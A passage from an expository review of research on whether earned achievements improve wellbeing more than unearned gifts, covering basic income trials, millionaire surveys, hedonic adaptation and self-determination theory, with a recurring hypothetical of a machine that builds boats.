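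The evidence on employment is similarly mixed. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counts 122 American pilots since 2017. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those trials had 500 or more recipients, and small trials can easily miss or exaggerate an effect of a few points.

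### Why the results differ

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and controls | 107 and 1,580 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Monthly payment | 1,200 euros | $1,000 |
| Increase in household income | 46% to 110% | About 40% |
| People in the household at the start | 1 | 3 on average |
| Share in work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Use of the money | Saved over a third | Spent nearly all, or worked less |
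| Effect on mental health | Lasting gain | Gain in the first year only |
| Effect on employment | None detected | Participation down 4.1 points |

The American recipients did not gain more than the Germans, although they were poorer and extra money usually does more for people who have less of it. Bohmann and colleagues offer three explanations. The main one is that the Germans had more individual control over the money, because they lived alone and could decide how to use the whole payment, while many of the Americans had to share theirs with partners and children. The second is that Germany has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so recipients could spend the money on improving their lives and did not need it for medical bills. The third is that the Germans did not leave the labour market.

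There is some evidence for the first explanation. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that the American recipients gave more money to friends and family, and that other members of their households earned about $1,700 a year less. So some of the payment bought time off for other people. Recipients' power over household decisions changed little, which fits the idea that the money went into a shared budget.

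But sharing alone cannot explain the difference. If the benefit depended only on money per person, an American in a household of three should have had about a third of the German gain in mental health, or 0.10 SD. The American trial rules out a gain even a third that large. Sharing also doesn't fit the timing, since the American recipients shared their homes from the first month and still felt much better during the first year.

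The explanation works better in two stages. At first, money relieves worry, and people in both countries felt that relief. The relief fades as they get used to the income, as satisfaction with income did in Germany. Any lasting benefit depends on what they have changed by then. The Germans had built up savings and were spending more time with friends. The Americans spent nearly all the money as it came in, and Miller and colleagues found no change in how much they slept or exercised. On this account, a payment has to be large enough to cover other people's needs and still leave something for such changes. This fits both trials, but Bohmann and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, such as paying people who live alone and people with families the same amount per head in the same country.

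The second explanation is also plausible. Before the trial, 29% of the American participants had no health insurance and 27% had skipped medical care because of the cost. Again, nobody has tested it by making the same payments under a stronger and a weaker safety net.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers recruited people. The Germans had applied for a basic income, and many probably already had some idea how they would use it. The Americans had answered a letter about $50 or more. German controls also had more reason to be disappointed. The first year of the American trial fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when extra cash may have been unusually comforting. None of this suggests that the payments did lasting harm in either country. The German result is good evidence that a steady unearned income can improve the lives of young, single, mostly employed people on modest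 incomes, but not that it would do the same for parents, older people or people without work.

### What a job gives people besides money

The third explanation, about employment, relies on the work of the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1980s she argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their time, contact with others, a share in a collective purpose, status, and regular activity. In her view, people need these five things for their mental health whatever their income.

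A bus driver whose shift starts at six plans his sleep and meals around it. He talks to the mechanics and to passengers who have travelled with him for years. He and his colleagues get a town to work, which none of them could do alone. He has an answer when a stranger asks what he does, and he has something to do for eight hours a day. If he stopped driving and someone replaced his wages in full, he would lose all five of these benefits unless he found them elsewhere, perhaps by volunteering or running a sports club.

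Nearly all the German recipients kept their jobs, so they gained unearned income without losing the benefits of work that Jahoda described. Their gains show how extra income affects people who are still working, but not what would happen if it replaced work. They also knew that the payments would last only three years, which gave them a good reason not to resign. Bohmann and colleagues acknowledge that people might cut back their work more under a longer programme.

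Too few recipients left work in the American trial for lost employment to be the main reason the money did not measurably improve mental health, although Bohmann and colleagues suggest that it may have offset the benefits. A fall of 4.1 percentage points in participation is about 41 people in every 1,000. To cancel an average gain of 0.31 SD among all 1,000, each of the 41 would have had to lose more than 7 SD of mental health, which is not realistic. Each would have had to lose more than 1 SD even to hide an average gain of 0.05 SD. The others worked slightly shorter hours, but that would hardly have affected the contact or status they got from their jobs.

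If an AI system replaced a bus driver and the company went on paying him, he would still lose the things that the German recipients kept, as the retired carpenter does when he has a machine build his boats.

### Earned and inherited fortunes

The cash trials compare people who got money with people who got little or none, so they cannot test the weak form of the claim, that something given adds less to wellbeing than something earned. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie believed that inheriting a great fortune "generally deadens the talents and energies" of the heir. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) examines whether inheriting a fortune also makes people less happy than earning one.

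Donnelly and colleagues used two surveys that a research firm had carried out for a large financial institution in 2012 and 2013, each covering 17 countries. The first had 2,129 participants worth at least $1.5 million, and the second had 2,026 worth at least $1 million. Participants ticked the main sources of their wealth, such as savings from earnings, business profits, personal investments, inheritance or a spouse. The researchers counted inheritance and a spouse as unearned, after 100 people recruited online had rated them that way, and calculated the unearned share of each person's ticked sources.

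In both surveys, millionaires with a larger unearned share were slightly less happy, after adjusting for wealth, age, sex, marriage, retirement and country. The effect size was 0.10 SD for life satisfaction in the first survey and 0.09 SD for happiness in the second. In the first survey, people who ticked only earned sources averaged 5.88 out of 7 for life satisfaction, and people who ticked only unearned sources averaged 5.66. In the second, the happiness averages were 7.89 and 7.66 out of 10. The unearned share explains only about 0.2% of the variation in people's answers.

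Donnelly and colleagues warn that these are correlations, and an unmeasured trait could easily produce ones this small. The formula for lottery-ticket bias applies here too. Suppose that conscientious people are more likely to earn their own fortunes, so that conscientiousness has a correlation of −0.25 with the unearned share, and that conscientiousness raises satisfaction by 0.2 on a standardised scale. Leaving it out would then create an apparent effect of −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05, which is the standardised coefficient in both surveys, even if earning the money made no difference. The surveys did not measure conscientiousness. A hidden trait could produce a large correlation only if it were so closely linked to both wealth and happiness that researchers would probably know about it already.

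Cause and effect may also run the other way, because happier people are more likely to finish college, win promotion and earn more. And some heirs may be less happy because they have lost a parent.

Even the link between unearned wealth and lower happiness is doubtful. In the first survey, before any adjustments, people who had become rich through a spouse were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.13), but inheritance was unrelated to satisfaction (−0.01). In the second, inheritance went with slightly lower happiness (−0.05), but wealth from a spouse was unrelated to it (0.00). If people were less happy because they had not earned their money, one would expect both sources to go with lower well-being in both surveys.

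The measure is also crude because it counts sources, not amounts of money. Someone who inherited $10 million, invested it and saved a little from a salary could tick three sources and count as only one-third unearned. Some heirs therefore look like earners, which could hide a larger difference between the two groups.

Millionaires who owed all their wealth to inheritance or marriage were still fairly satisfied on average, and the surveys provide no evidence that they would have been happier without the money.

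## Do people get used to what they are given?

In both guaranteed income trials, some of the gains faded while the payments were still arriving. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, in which a change affects people's wellbeing less as they get used to it. This matters for the weak form of the claim because a gift and an achievement might feel equally good at first, but the pleasure might fade at different speeds. If the machine's user stops noticing his boat by midsummer and the builder is still pleased with hers ten years later, she has gained more from her boat.

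### Contrast and habituation

Psychologists first developed adaptation-level theory to explain how people judge things like weight. A suitcase feels heavier after a day of lifting pillows than after a day of lifting pianos. In the 1940s Harry Helson proposed that people judge each thing against a neutral point, the adaptation level. This is a kind of average of their past experiences, so it shifts with each new one.

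Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe how Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea of adaptation to happiness in 1971. On their account, good things please people only while those things are better than what they are used to, so lasting happiness would take an endless supply of new good things. They called this the hedonic treadmill. They concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost anything would be better than what that person was used to.

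Two mechanisms are at work, and Brickman later relied on both in his study of lottery winners. Habituation reduces the pleasure of the new thing itself, so after a summer the machine's user hardly notices his boat. Contrast weakens other pleasures, so fishing from the bank, which he used to enjoy, now seems dull by comparison.

A simple model covers both mechanisms. Let *x* be how good a person's situation is and *a* the level they are used to. Pleasure is the gap between them, and in each period *a* closes a fixed share, *s*, of that gap:

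*pleasure = x − a*

*next period's a = a + s × (x − a)*

The table shows invented numbers for two people who both start with *x* and *a* at zero. One receives a single gain of 4, and the other gains 1 in every period. The share *s* is one half.

| Period | Single gain of 4: *x* | *a* | Pleasure | Gain of 1 each period: *x* | *a* | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
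| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.125 | 1.875 |

By the fourth period both people have the same amount, but the one who got there gradually enjoys it nearly four times as much. If the gains of 1 continue, pleasure approaches 2 and stays there, because each period half of the gap of 2 closes and the new gain of 1 restores it. This is the treadmill, where the person has to keep gaining to feel the same. The model also produces contrast. In the third period, the person with the single gain is used to 3, so an afternoon worth 2, which would once have been a pleasure, falls short by 1.

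Losing a good is worse than never having had it, at least for a while. Suppose the machine lends someone a boat worth 4 and takes it back after three periods. He enjoys 4, then 2, then 1, a total of 7. By then he is used to 3.5, so losing the boat feels like −3.5, then −1.75, and so on, which adds up to −7 and cancels everything he gained from the loan. But the German recipients were still more satisfied 18 months after their payments ended, which is one reason to doubt that the model covers everything.

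The model simplifies a 1999 formula by the economists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, which included a constant for things that feel good no matter how used to them a person is. Luhmann and Intelisano's example is the start of a new romance, which is a pleasure whether or not it is the first. If the company of friends who help with the planking is this kind of pleasure, the builder will enjoy it every winter.

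The calculation does not depend on how a person came by a gain. If the effects of achievements do last longer than those of gifts, the reason must be something the model includes, such as the size and timing of the gains, the speed of adaptation, or the constant.

### Set points

In the original treadmill theory, everyone returned to a neutral mood. Later psychologists proposed that each person returns to their own level, called the set point, which depends largely on genes. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from twin studies that the stable part of wellbeing is about 80% heritable, and wrote that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller".

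That conclusion was too strong. Most estimates of the heritability of wellbeing are between 30% and 40%. The higher figure leaves out everything that varies over time. Heritability also describes differences between people in a particular population. It is higher where people live in similar conditions, even if their genes have the same effect, so it doesn't limit how much a change in conditions could improve someone's wellbeing.

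Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, kept the idea of adaptation but proposed five revisions:

- Set points are usually positive, not neutral. In the World Values Survey, 80% of people said they were very or quite happy.
- They differ between people, partly because of inborn temperament.
- One person can have several, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions.
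- They can change. In a German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people had a significantly different level of life satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five.
- People differ in how far they adapt to the same event.

Marriage illustrates the last point. On average, the Germans who married became more satisfied for a short time and then returned to their earlier level. But many years later, some were still well above that level and others were below it.

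People whose satisfaction returns to its starting level may still be benefiting from what they gained. Luhmann and Intelisano report a comparison of married people with similar people who had stayed single. The married people's satisfaction was back where it started, but the single people's had fallen over the same years, so the married people were probably better off than they would have been otherwise.

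The clearest cases of people not adapting come after misfortunes. People in two national surveys who became fully disabled were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before and recovered very little over about the next seven years. Widowed people took about eight years to get close to their earlier level. Diener and colleagues found no comparably lasting effects of good events, so people can't count on the benefits of a gift lasting as long as the harm from a serious loss.

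### Losing work, finding it and retiring

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) is the largest synthesis of this research. It combined results from 188 publications, covering 65,911 people, to see how wellbeing changed after eight events: marriage, divorce, bereavement, childbirth, unemployment, re-employment, retirement and moving to a new place. Most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than they affected feelings. The effects did not depend on whether an event was supposedly good or bad.

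Three of the events concern work, which people may lose when machines can do their jobs. In Gander and colleagues' summary, unemployment affected life satisfaction and feelings about equally, while re-employment affected feelings more. Life satisfaction adapted more than feelings did. Luhmann and Intelisano interpret this and other reviews as showing that people usually adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years, but that the effects of unemployment are more permanent.

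*The Impact of Employment Transitions on Subjective Well-Being* (Hurd, Rohwedder and Tassot, 2015) used 42 rounds of an American survey between 2009 and 2013. Wellbeing fell in the first month of unemployment and changed very little after that. It rose when people found work again, and the gain did not fade after the first month. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used twenty years of German data. It found that people might have adapted completely to marriage, divorce, widowhood, childbirth and layoffs, but found little sign that men adapted to unemployment.

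Researchers have disagreed about whether people who lose a job become as satisfied with life as they were before once they find a new one. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and three colleagues studied more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that people remained less satisfied than before even after they were working again. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), this lasting drop did not appear in later studies that controlled better for other differences between people.

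People mostly regain jobs through their own effort, and the benefits last. This isn't clear evidence in favour of earned goods, because the lasting benefit is relief from a continuing misfortune, much of it financial. The chapter from Replication Index attributes most of the link between unemployment and life satisfaction in Germany to people's dissatisfaction with their income. It also gives some weight to status, purpose and the structure of the day, three of the five things Jahoda thought a job provides.

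Retirement helps to separate these causes, because retired people have also stopped working but usually keep an income and a respectable answer when asked what they do. Henning and colleagues (2023) report that in the 2012 synthesis, life satisfaction fell slightly after retirement and people later adapted. Luhmann and colleagues therefore judged retirement a rather neutral event. More recent studies with more complex designs found a short-term improvement. Stopping work therefore does not have to make people much worse off. However, retired people expected to stop and have usually had decades to build up skills, friendships and a reputation, unlike a bus driver who loses his job to a machine at 35.

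### Houses given and houses bought

In an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, randomly chosen poor families received prefabricated houses. They had been living in shacks made of materials such as cardboard and tin. Replication Index reports that the families' satisfaction with their housing rose substantially and stayed higher. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but that gain had disappeared within about 28 months.

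People who move into a better home by their own means show a similar pattern, so this is weaker support than it seems for the idea that gifts wear off. A German study followed movers from five years before the move to five years after it. Their satisfaction with housing rose and stayed above its level in the old home, but their life satisfaction hardly changed at any point. The movers were much richer than the families in the trial and had chosen when to move, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Still, if the way people get a house made a large difference to how long they enjoyed it, we would expect the movers to have had a longer-lasting gain in life satisfaction than the families, and they did not.

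The fading may also reflect a loss of attention more than a loss of pleasure. Both groups still liked their homes when asked about them. Replication Index suggests that people asked about life in general think of their health, work and relationships rather than their house. If so, survey questions about life as a whole will understate how much a good house benefits the people in it, whoever paid for it.

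### New activities and new circumstances

The research that seems to favour effort most directly is Sheldon and Lyubomirsky's *Achieving Sustainable Gains in Happiness* (2006). The two psychologists argued that people adapt quickly to changes in their circumstances, such as a new car or a raise, because these soon become fixed facts of life. Gains from new activities, such as taking up exercise or starting a project, should last longer because the activities keep producing varied experiences. They tested this in three studies of American students.

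In the first study, students signed up to describe a recent positive change in either their activities or their circumstances. The psychologists dropped 78 of the 224 because they described a change that didn't match the kind they had signed up for. On a five-point scale, the remaining 82 students with a new activity said they had got used to it less than the 64 with a new circumstance (2.96 against 3.57). They also said it added more variety to their lives (3.43 against 2.90).

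In the second study, 669 students reported their wellbeing at the start, middle and end of a semester. Halfway through, they also rated how much positive change of each kind they had experienced since the start. The third study repeated this with 204 students and more detailed questions about the changes. The table shows how strongly each kind of change predicted wellbeing, after adjusting for wellbeing at the start. A figure of 0.12 means that students who rated the change 1 SD higher scored 0.12 SD higher on wellbeing.

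| Kind of change | Second study, mid-semester | Second study, end | Third study, mid-semester | Third study, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New activities | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| New circumstances | 0.10 | 0.01* | 0.12 | 0.03* |

*Not statistically significant.

Both kinds of change were linked to higher wellbeing at first, but by the end of the semester only new activities were. The pattern appeared in both studies, but the effects were small. In the second study, the students with the most new activities stayed about as happy as they had been at the start, while the others became less happy.

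The contrast is also less certain than it looks, because a statistically significant coefficient and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two end-of-semester coefficients is about 2 standard errors in the second study, close to the usual threshold for significance, and about 1.7 in the third, below the threshold. Together, the studies make a real difference likely, but they estimate its size only roughly.

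The students rated both their changes and their wellbeing themselves, so someone in a good mood halfway through the semester might have remembered the changes more fondly. Nobody assigned the students to one kind of change or the other, so those with the energy to join a club might have had a better semester anyway. The studies lasted a single semester, so they don't show whether the benefits of a new activity last for years.

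The most important limitation for the question of earned goods is that the psychologists' category of circumstances can include things people earned. They told students that an activity was something they had chosen to do and "which takes effort on your part", while circumstances were facts about their lives, such as money, living arrangements or the number of courses they were taking. One student whose change counted as a circumstance wrote about being initiated into a fraternity and no longer having to worry about the requirements. That student had presumably worked to get in. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky also list a raise as a circumstance, and people often earn their raises.

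The studies therefore compared things that were still going on with things that were over. On this division, the builder's winter in the shed was an activity, but her finished boat is a circumstance, and so is the machine user's boat. If he starts rowing up the river every Saturday to fish, he has taken up an activity with a boat he did nothing to earn. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky concluded that "effort and hard work offer the most promising route to happiness". Their results fit that conclusion, but would fit equally well if the activities helped because they were varied and continuing. Students might then have benefited just as much from a new activity that was varied but easy.

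### The pie chart and its revision

The 2006 studies grew out of a model that Sheldon and Lyubomirsky published with David Schkade in 2005. It became famous as a pie chart that attributed 50% of the differences in people's happiness to genes, 10% to circumstances and 40% to intentional activities. Popular accounts often took this to mean that people controlled 40% of their own happiness.

Sheldon and Lyubomirsky have since withdrawn most of this. In *Revisiting the Sustainable Happiness Model and Pie Chart* (2019), they write that the chart seems to have "outlived its usefulness" and that 40% was probably too high. They had reasoned that whatever genes and circumstances did not explain must leave room for activities, but this remainder also includes errors in measuring happiness and every influence that nobody had thought to measure. They still hold that people can become lastingly happier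 through what they do, though by less than they first believed. They also describe the 2006 research as an experiment with randomly assigned changes, but in the 2006 paper students reported changes that had already happened.

Some of their later evidence suggests that effort alone is not enough. In an eight-month study, they and two colleagues assigned people to write letters of gratitude, imagine a good future, or list what they had done that week. People who put more effort into the first two exercises gained more from them, but extra effort on the list made no difference.

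### Varied gifts and finished achievements

In the same paper, Sheldon and Lyubomirsky describe a newer model in which people can slow their adaptation to any positive change, including a change in circumstances. A change keeps its effect longer if it continues to produce varied and surprising experiences and the person appreciates it. The effect fades faster if the person starts wanting something better. In a study, 488 students named the best thing that had happened to them in the previous six weeks, such as a new relationship, an unexpected achievement or a personal resolution, and their answers fitted this model well.

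If this is right, the same rules apply to gifts. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of a person who spends a raise only on restaurant dinners and gets used to it sooner than one who spends it on many different things. A machine that supplied a boat in May, a song for a friend's birthday in June and a garden plan in July would slow adaptation in the same way as a series of varied activities. It could also deliver the boat in stages, much as the builder gets hers a plank at a time. If doubling the gap between *x* and *a* less than doubles the pleasure, several small gains bring more pleasure than one big gain of the same total size. For example, if pleasure is the square root of the gap, a single gain of 4 brings a total of about 6.8 in the long run, while four gains of 1 in successive periods bring about 8.2.

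A machine that gives people things might raise their expectations, so that each gift has to be better than the last to please them. But the same can happen to people who achieve things. A builder who loved her first boat may find her third ordinary unless it is larger or faster, and a person who wins a promotion may soon be thinking about the next one.

The best evidence that the benefits of achievement last comes from a study in which Sheldon and another colleague followed students through university. Students who reached the goals they had set themselves in their first semester had higher wellbeing at the end of it, and reaching those goals still predicted higher wellbeing three years later, a much longer period than in the 2006 studies. However, capable or well-supported students may both reach their goals and stay happier, or reaching one goal may have led students to set and reach others,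 giving them a steady series of gains. The study also had no group who got the same results without working for them, so it does not show that the benefits of an achievement last longer than those of a gift.

Adaptation by itself is not a reason to prefer earned goods. Someone who gets a boat from a machine and takes it to a different stretch of river each weekend will probably tire of it more slowly than someone who builds a boat and leaves it in the shed.

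## Autonomy, competence and connection to others

The effects of gifts and achievements seem to wear off in much the same way. If achieving something is still better for people than receiving it, the reason may be what they do and feel along the way. The best-known psychological account of this is self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s. They argue that people do well when their lives satisfy three basic needs: autonomy, which the German cash recipients gained; competence, the sense of being effective at what one does; and relatedness, the sense of being connected to other people.

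In these terms, building her boat over the winter did the builder good if she chose the project freely, got better at it and enjoyed the company of the friends who helped. The machine's user didn't build his boat, but he could have satisfied the same needs by coaching a football team.

### Why needs and not preferences

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, define a need as something people must have to grow and stay psychologically healthy. They compare people to plants, which we know need water because they flourish with it and wither without it. Similarly, something is a psychological need if people reliably do better with it and worse without it, whether or not they care about it. On this view, someone who was never good at anything would suffer even if he said he had no wish to be.

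Most of the things people want fail this test. In the 1930s the psychologist Henry Murray listed many needs, including dominance, greed and self-degradation. Plenty of people live well without much power or many possessions, so Deci and Ryan count these as motives rather than needs. They claim that nobody develops in a fully healthy way while neglecting any of their own three needs. A contented hermit would refute this, unless psychologists took his solitude as proof that he was unhealthy. A fair test therefore needs a measure of health that does not already include the needs.

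Deci and Ryan also think that people are active by nature. They reject an older view, on which people act only to remove some lack, such as hunger, and rest once nothing is missing. On that view, a machine that removed every lack would leave people content. In Deci and Ryan's example, a man sits down at a keyboard in the evening and loses himself in a piece of music. He isn't playing to feel competent or free, but he would not enjoy it if someone had forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him.

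The longer people go without food, the harder they look for it, but people who go without autonomy, competence or relatedness often settle for a substitute or give up, which can make the need harder to satisfy later. If so, boredom won't necessarily lead someone who has stopped doing anything difficult to start again.

### Experiments on choice, praise and payment

Deci and Ryan (2008) write that they arrived at the three needs through "empirical methods and inductive reasoning". They started from intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. In the early 1970s Deci found that paying people for an interesting activity could reduce their intrinsic motivation, while telling them they had done well could sustain or increase it.

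Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, attribute the difference to how people experience a reward. A reward that feels controlling reduces their sense of autonomy, while one that feels like recognition for doing well increases their sense of competence. Later experimenters found that surveillance, threats and controlling language also reduced intrinsic motivation, and that a meaningful choice usually increased it. Feeling competent did not increase intrinsic motivation unless people also felt free.

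These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers decided who got the choice, the praise or the payment. But they mainly measured people's motivation, not how well their lives went. The evidence on relatedness is also less general, since people can be absorbed in a puzzle alone, and Ryan and Deci claim only that relatedness supports intrinsic motivation for many activities. The evidence for a link to wellbeing comes mostly from studies of people pursuing goals in everyday life.

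### From a goal to wellbeing

The most influential of these studies is by Kennon Sheldon, who later compared new activities with new circumstances, and Andrew Elliot. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, proposed a sequence that they called the self-concordance model:

1. A person takes up a goal that fits their interests and values. Sheldon and Elliot call such a goal self-concordant.
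2. Because the goal fits, the person keeps putting effort into it.
3. The effort makes them more likely to attain it.
4. During the striving, they have daily experiences of autonomy, competence and relatedness, which add up.
5. These experiences improve their wellbeing, and attaining a self-concordant goal improves it more than attaining another kind.

The model implies that hard-won success can be worth little to the person who achieves it. *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being* (Sezer, Riddell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the tennis player Andre Agassi, whose father made him play from early childhood. When he became the best player in the world in 1995, he felt empty.

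Sheldon and Elliot tested the model on three data sets that tracked people over time. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)* describes the first, in which 169 American students listed ten things they typically tried to do in daily life. They rated four possible reasons for each, from 1 to 9: that other people or the situation demanded it, that they would otherwise feel ashamed or guilty, that they believed it was important, and that they enjoyed it. The self-concordance score adds the ratings for importance and enjoyment and subtracts the ratings for pressure and guilt. If the builder gave 7 for importance, 8 for enjoyment, 2 for pressure and 1 for guilt, her goal would score 12. A man who built a boat mainly because his father expected it might give 4, 3, 8 and 7, for a score of −8.

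Three times during the semester, the students also rated their progress on each goal. Those with more self-concordant goals were happier at the start (a correlation of 0.29) and three months later (0.19). But self-concordance predicted a rise in happiness only in combination with progress, and that effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.11).

With the second data set, Sheldon and Elliot examined how satisfying the three needs during a semester related to changes in wellbeing, without looking at goals. In the third data set, which is also in the World Database of Happiness, 73 students each named three goals and rated their progress eight times. This time, both progress (0.28) and self-concordance (0.19) predicted a rise in happiness. Sheldon and Elliot report that the model fitted all three data sets satisfactorily.

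*Goal striving, goal attainment, and well-being* (2007) found a similar pattern among 210 British athletes. Those who pursued a goal for their own reasons tried harder, and greater effort went with reaching the goal, meeting their needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others, and feeling better. Sheldon and Houser-Marko found that this sequence can repeat. First-year students who reached their goals in the first semester chose goals for the second that better fit their own interests and values, and did better at those too.

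### What the combined studies show

Sezer and colleagues combined the results of 25 years of research. The table shows the average correlations across the 34 studies that used a self-concordance score. "Effort" includes related measures such as commitment to the goal and confidence about reaching it.

| | Effort | Goal progress | Need satisfaction | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-concordance | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
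| Effort | | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Goal progress | | | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Need satisfaction | | | | 0.70 |

Every step of the model has some support, and need satisfaction has the closest link to wellbeing. Sezer and colleagues also estimated the strength of each step after adjusting for differences between the studies. Multiplying the estimates along a route gives its overall size. The route through effort and progress comes to about 0.42 × 0.75 × 0.45 × 0.70, or 0.1, while the direct route from self-concordance to need satisfaction to wellbeing comes to 0.46 × 0.70, or 0.32. So most of the benefit associated with a self-concordant goal goes with pursuing something one cares about, rather than with trying harder or getting further. A machine that delivers the result at the start takes away that pursuit.

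The evidence is weakest for the idea, illustrated by Agassi's story, that attaining a goal does people more good when the goal is really their own. Sezer and colleagues found only five tests of it. Both of Sheldon and Elliot's tests supported it. A third did too, but that study's model fitted better without the effect. A fourth found no effect, and an unpublished fifth found the opposite.

### What people aim for

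The content of a goal may matter as well as the reasons for pursuing it. Ryan, Deci and their colleagues distinguish intrinsic goals (personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health) from extrinsic ones (money, fame and an attractive image). They expect only the intrinsic goals to satisfy the three needs.

Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009) tested this in *The path taken* by surveying 147 Americans one and two years after they graduated from college. The graduates rated how important each aim was to them and how far they had attained it. For both types of aim, those who valued an aim more had got further with it a year later. The table shows how attainment predicted wellbeing (life satisfaction, self-esteem and pleasant feelings) and ill-being (anxiety, unpleasant feelings and physical symptoms such as headaches). Each coefficient compares people who had attained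 the other type of aim to the same degree.

| Attainment of | Wellbeing, second year | Ill-being, second year | Change in wellbeing over the year | Change in ill-being over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic aims | 0.77 | −0.66 | 0.63 | −0.59 |
| Extrinsic aims | 0.00* | 0.38 | −0.02* | 0.27* |

*Not statistically significant.

The study's data do not support a claim as strong as the University of Rochester's (2009) announcement that progress towards money, looks and admiration "can actually make a person less happy". The link between extrinsic success and growing ill-being fell just short of significance. Before any adjustment, graduates who had done better at extrinsic aims were slightly happier (an average correlation of 0.19) and no more distressed (0.03). On a scale from 1 to 7, the graduates rated their attainment of wealth at only 2.3 and of fame at 2.2 on average, so the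 study provides little evidence about people who become rich or famous. The lottery studies are better evidence about money, and they found a modest gain in life satisfaction.

Niemiec and colleagues also found that need satisfaction accounted for most of the link between intrinsic aims and wellbeing. The coefficient for that link fell from 0.63 to 0.16 once they included need satisfaction. However, the need scores from the first year are odd. They were unrelated to the same people's need scores a year later, and they were not associated with higher life satisfaction even at the time, although the correlations with life satisfaction in the second year were between 0.50 and 0.59. Either the needs hardly mattered one year after graduation, which would contradict the theory, or there was a fault in the data, such as scores matched to the wrong people. Hope, Holding and colleagues (2019), in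 *The path from intrinsic aspirations to subjective well-being*, report a similar role for the needs in a larger study, so the general finding does not depend on this one.

Some of these aims are easier than others for a machine to fulfil without effort from the person. It could earn someone money or produce flattering pictures of them. Growth, friendship and community involvement consist of things a person does, so a machine can only help with them. Health is an exception, because a new drug can cure someone who only has to swallow it.

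### Cause, effect and questionnaires

Nearly all the evidence on goals and wellbeing is correlational. Cheerful people may choose goals they enjoy, make better progress and feel more competent because they are cheerful. Following people over time helps, since researchers can adjust for how happy they were at the start. But if a student falls ill in October, both her progress and her happiness may suffer, and the data will look as if the lack of progress made her unhappy. The experiments on choice and praise do show cause and effect, which arguably makes the rest of the sequence more believable, but they do not test whether satisfying the needs makes people happier for years.

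Another objection is that the same people report everything, often in a single sitting. This was the case in 19 of the 34 studies in the table of correlations. If people's mood on the day accounted for a quarter of the variation in both their effort ratings and their wellbeing ratings, mood alone would create a correlation of √0.25 × √0.25 = 0.25 between the two, even if effort had no effect on wellbeing. Sezer and colleagues think measuring both in the same way explains part of the very high correlation between effort and progress.

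Some of the questions also overlap. In the questionnaire Niemiec and colleagues used, people who agree that their friends tell them they are good at what they do score higher on competence, and they will probably score well on self-esteem too. Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure whether people feel free, capable and connected, but the correlation of 0.70 between need satisfaction and wellbeing probably exaggerates the effect of one on the other.

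### What the theory implies for each need

**Competence** is the need most directly at risk, because a person who receives a finished boat has no chance to be good at making one. As with the retired carpenter, the loss is greatest for people who used to do the work themselves. But a machine can also add to competence by doing only the part that is too hard. A beginner who would have given up at the first curved plank may finish the boat if the machine cuts that plank for her. Deci and Ryan hold that tasks far beyond people's abilities frustrate them, so doing everything oneself is not always best.

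**Autonomy** may rise or fall, depending on who chooses. People who can ask for whatever they want have more options. But if the machine detects the carpenter sharpening his tools and orders him a boat before he asks, it has made his choice for him. Autonomy would also fall if an employer required people to hand over to AI the part of their work they liked best. This is one reason psychologists have begun to apply the theory to AI at work.

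**Relatedness** depends on whether people still spend time together when they no longer need each other's help. Once a machine builds the carpenter's boats, his friends lose the satisfaction of being useful to him. They might go fishing together instead and enjoy it more than carrying timber. But someone has to suggest a fishing trip, whereas they used to meet every winter to help with the planking.

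Deci and Ryan do not think that satisfying one need makes up for the lack of another. If they are right, someone with complete freedom and good friends would still be worse off if machines did everything they might have become good at. This supports the strong form of the claim, but only for people who lose a source of autonomy, competence or connection to others and don't replace it.

### A washing machine and a love letter

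Suppose a woman washes her family's sheets by hand every Monday and then buys a washing machine. She washed them because they were dirty and nobody else would do it, so the task would score low on Sheldon and Elliot's measure of self-concordance. She loses some skill at removing stains, which she may not miss, and gains most of a day to use as she likes. She loses no company if she did the washing alone at home, but she may lose a good deal if she did it at a public wash house where she met her neighbours each week. The theory implies that she will be better off in most cases, especially if she spends her Mondays on something she cares about.

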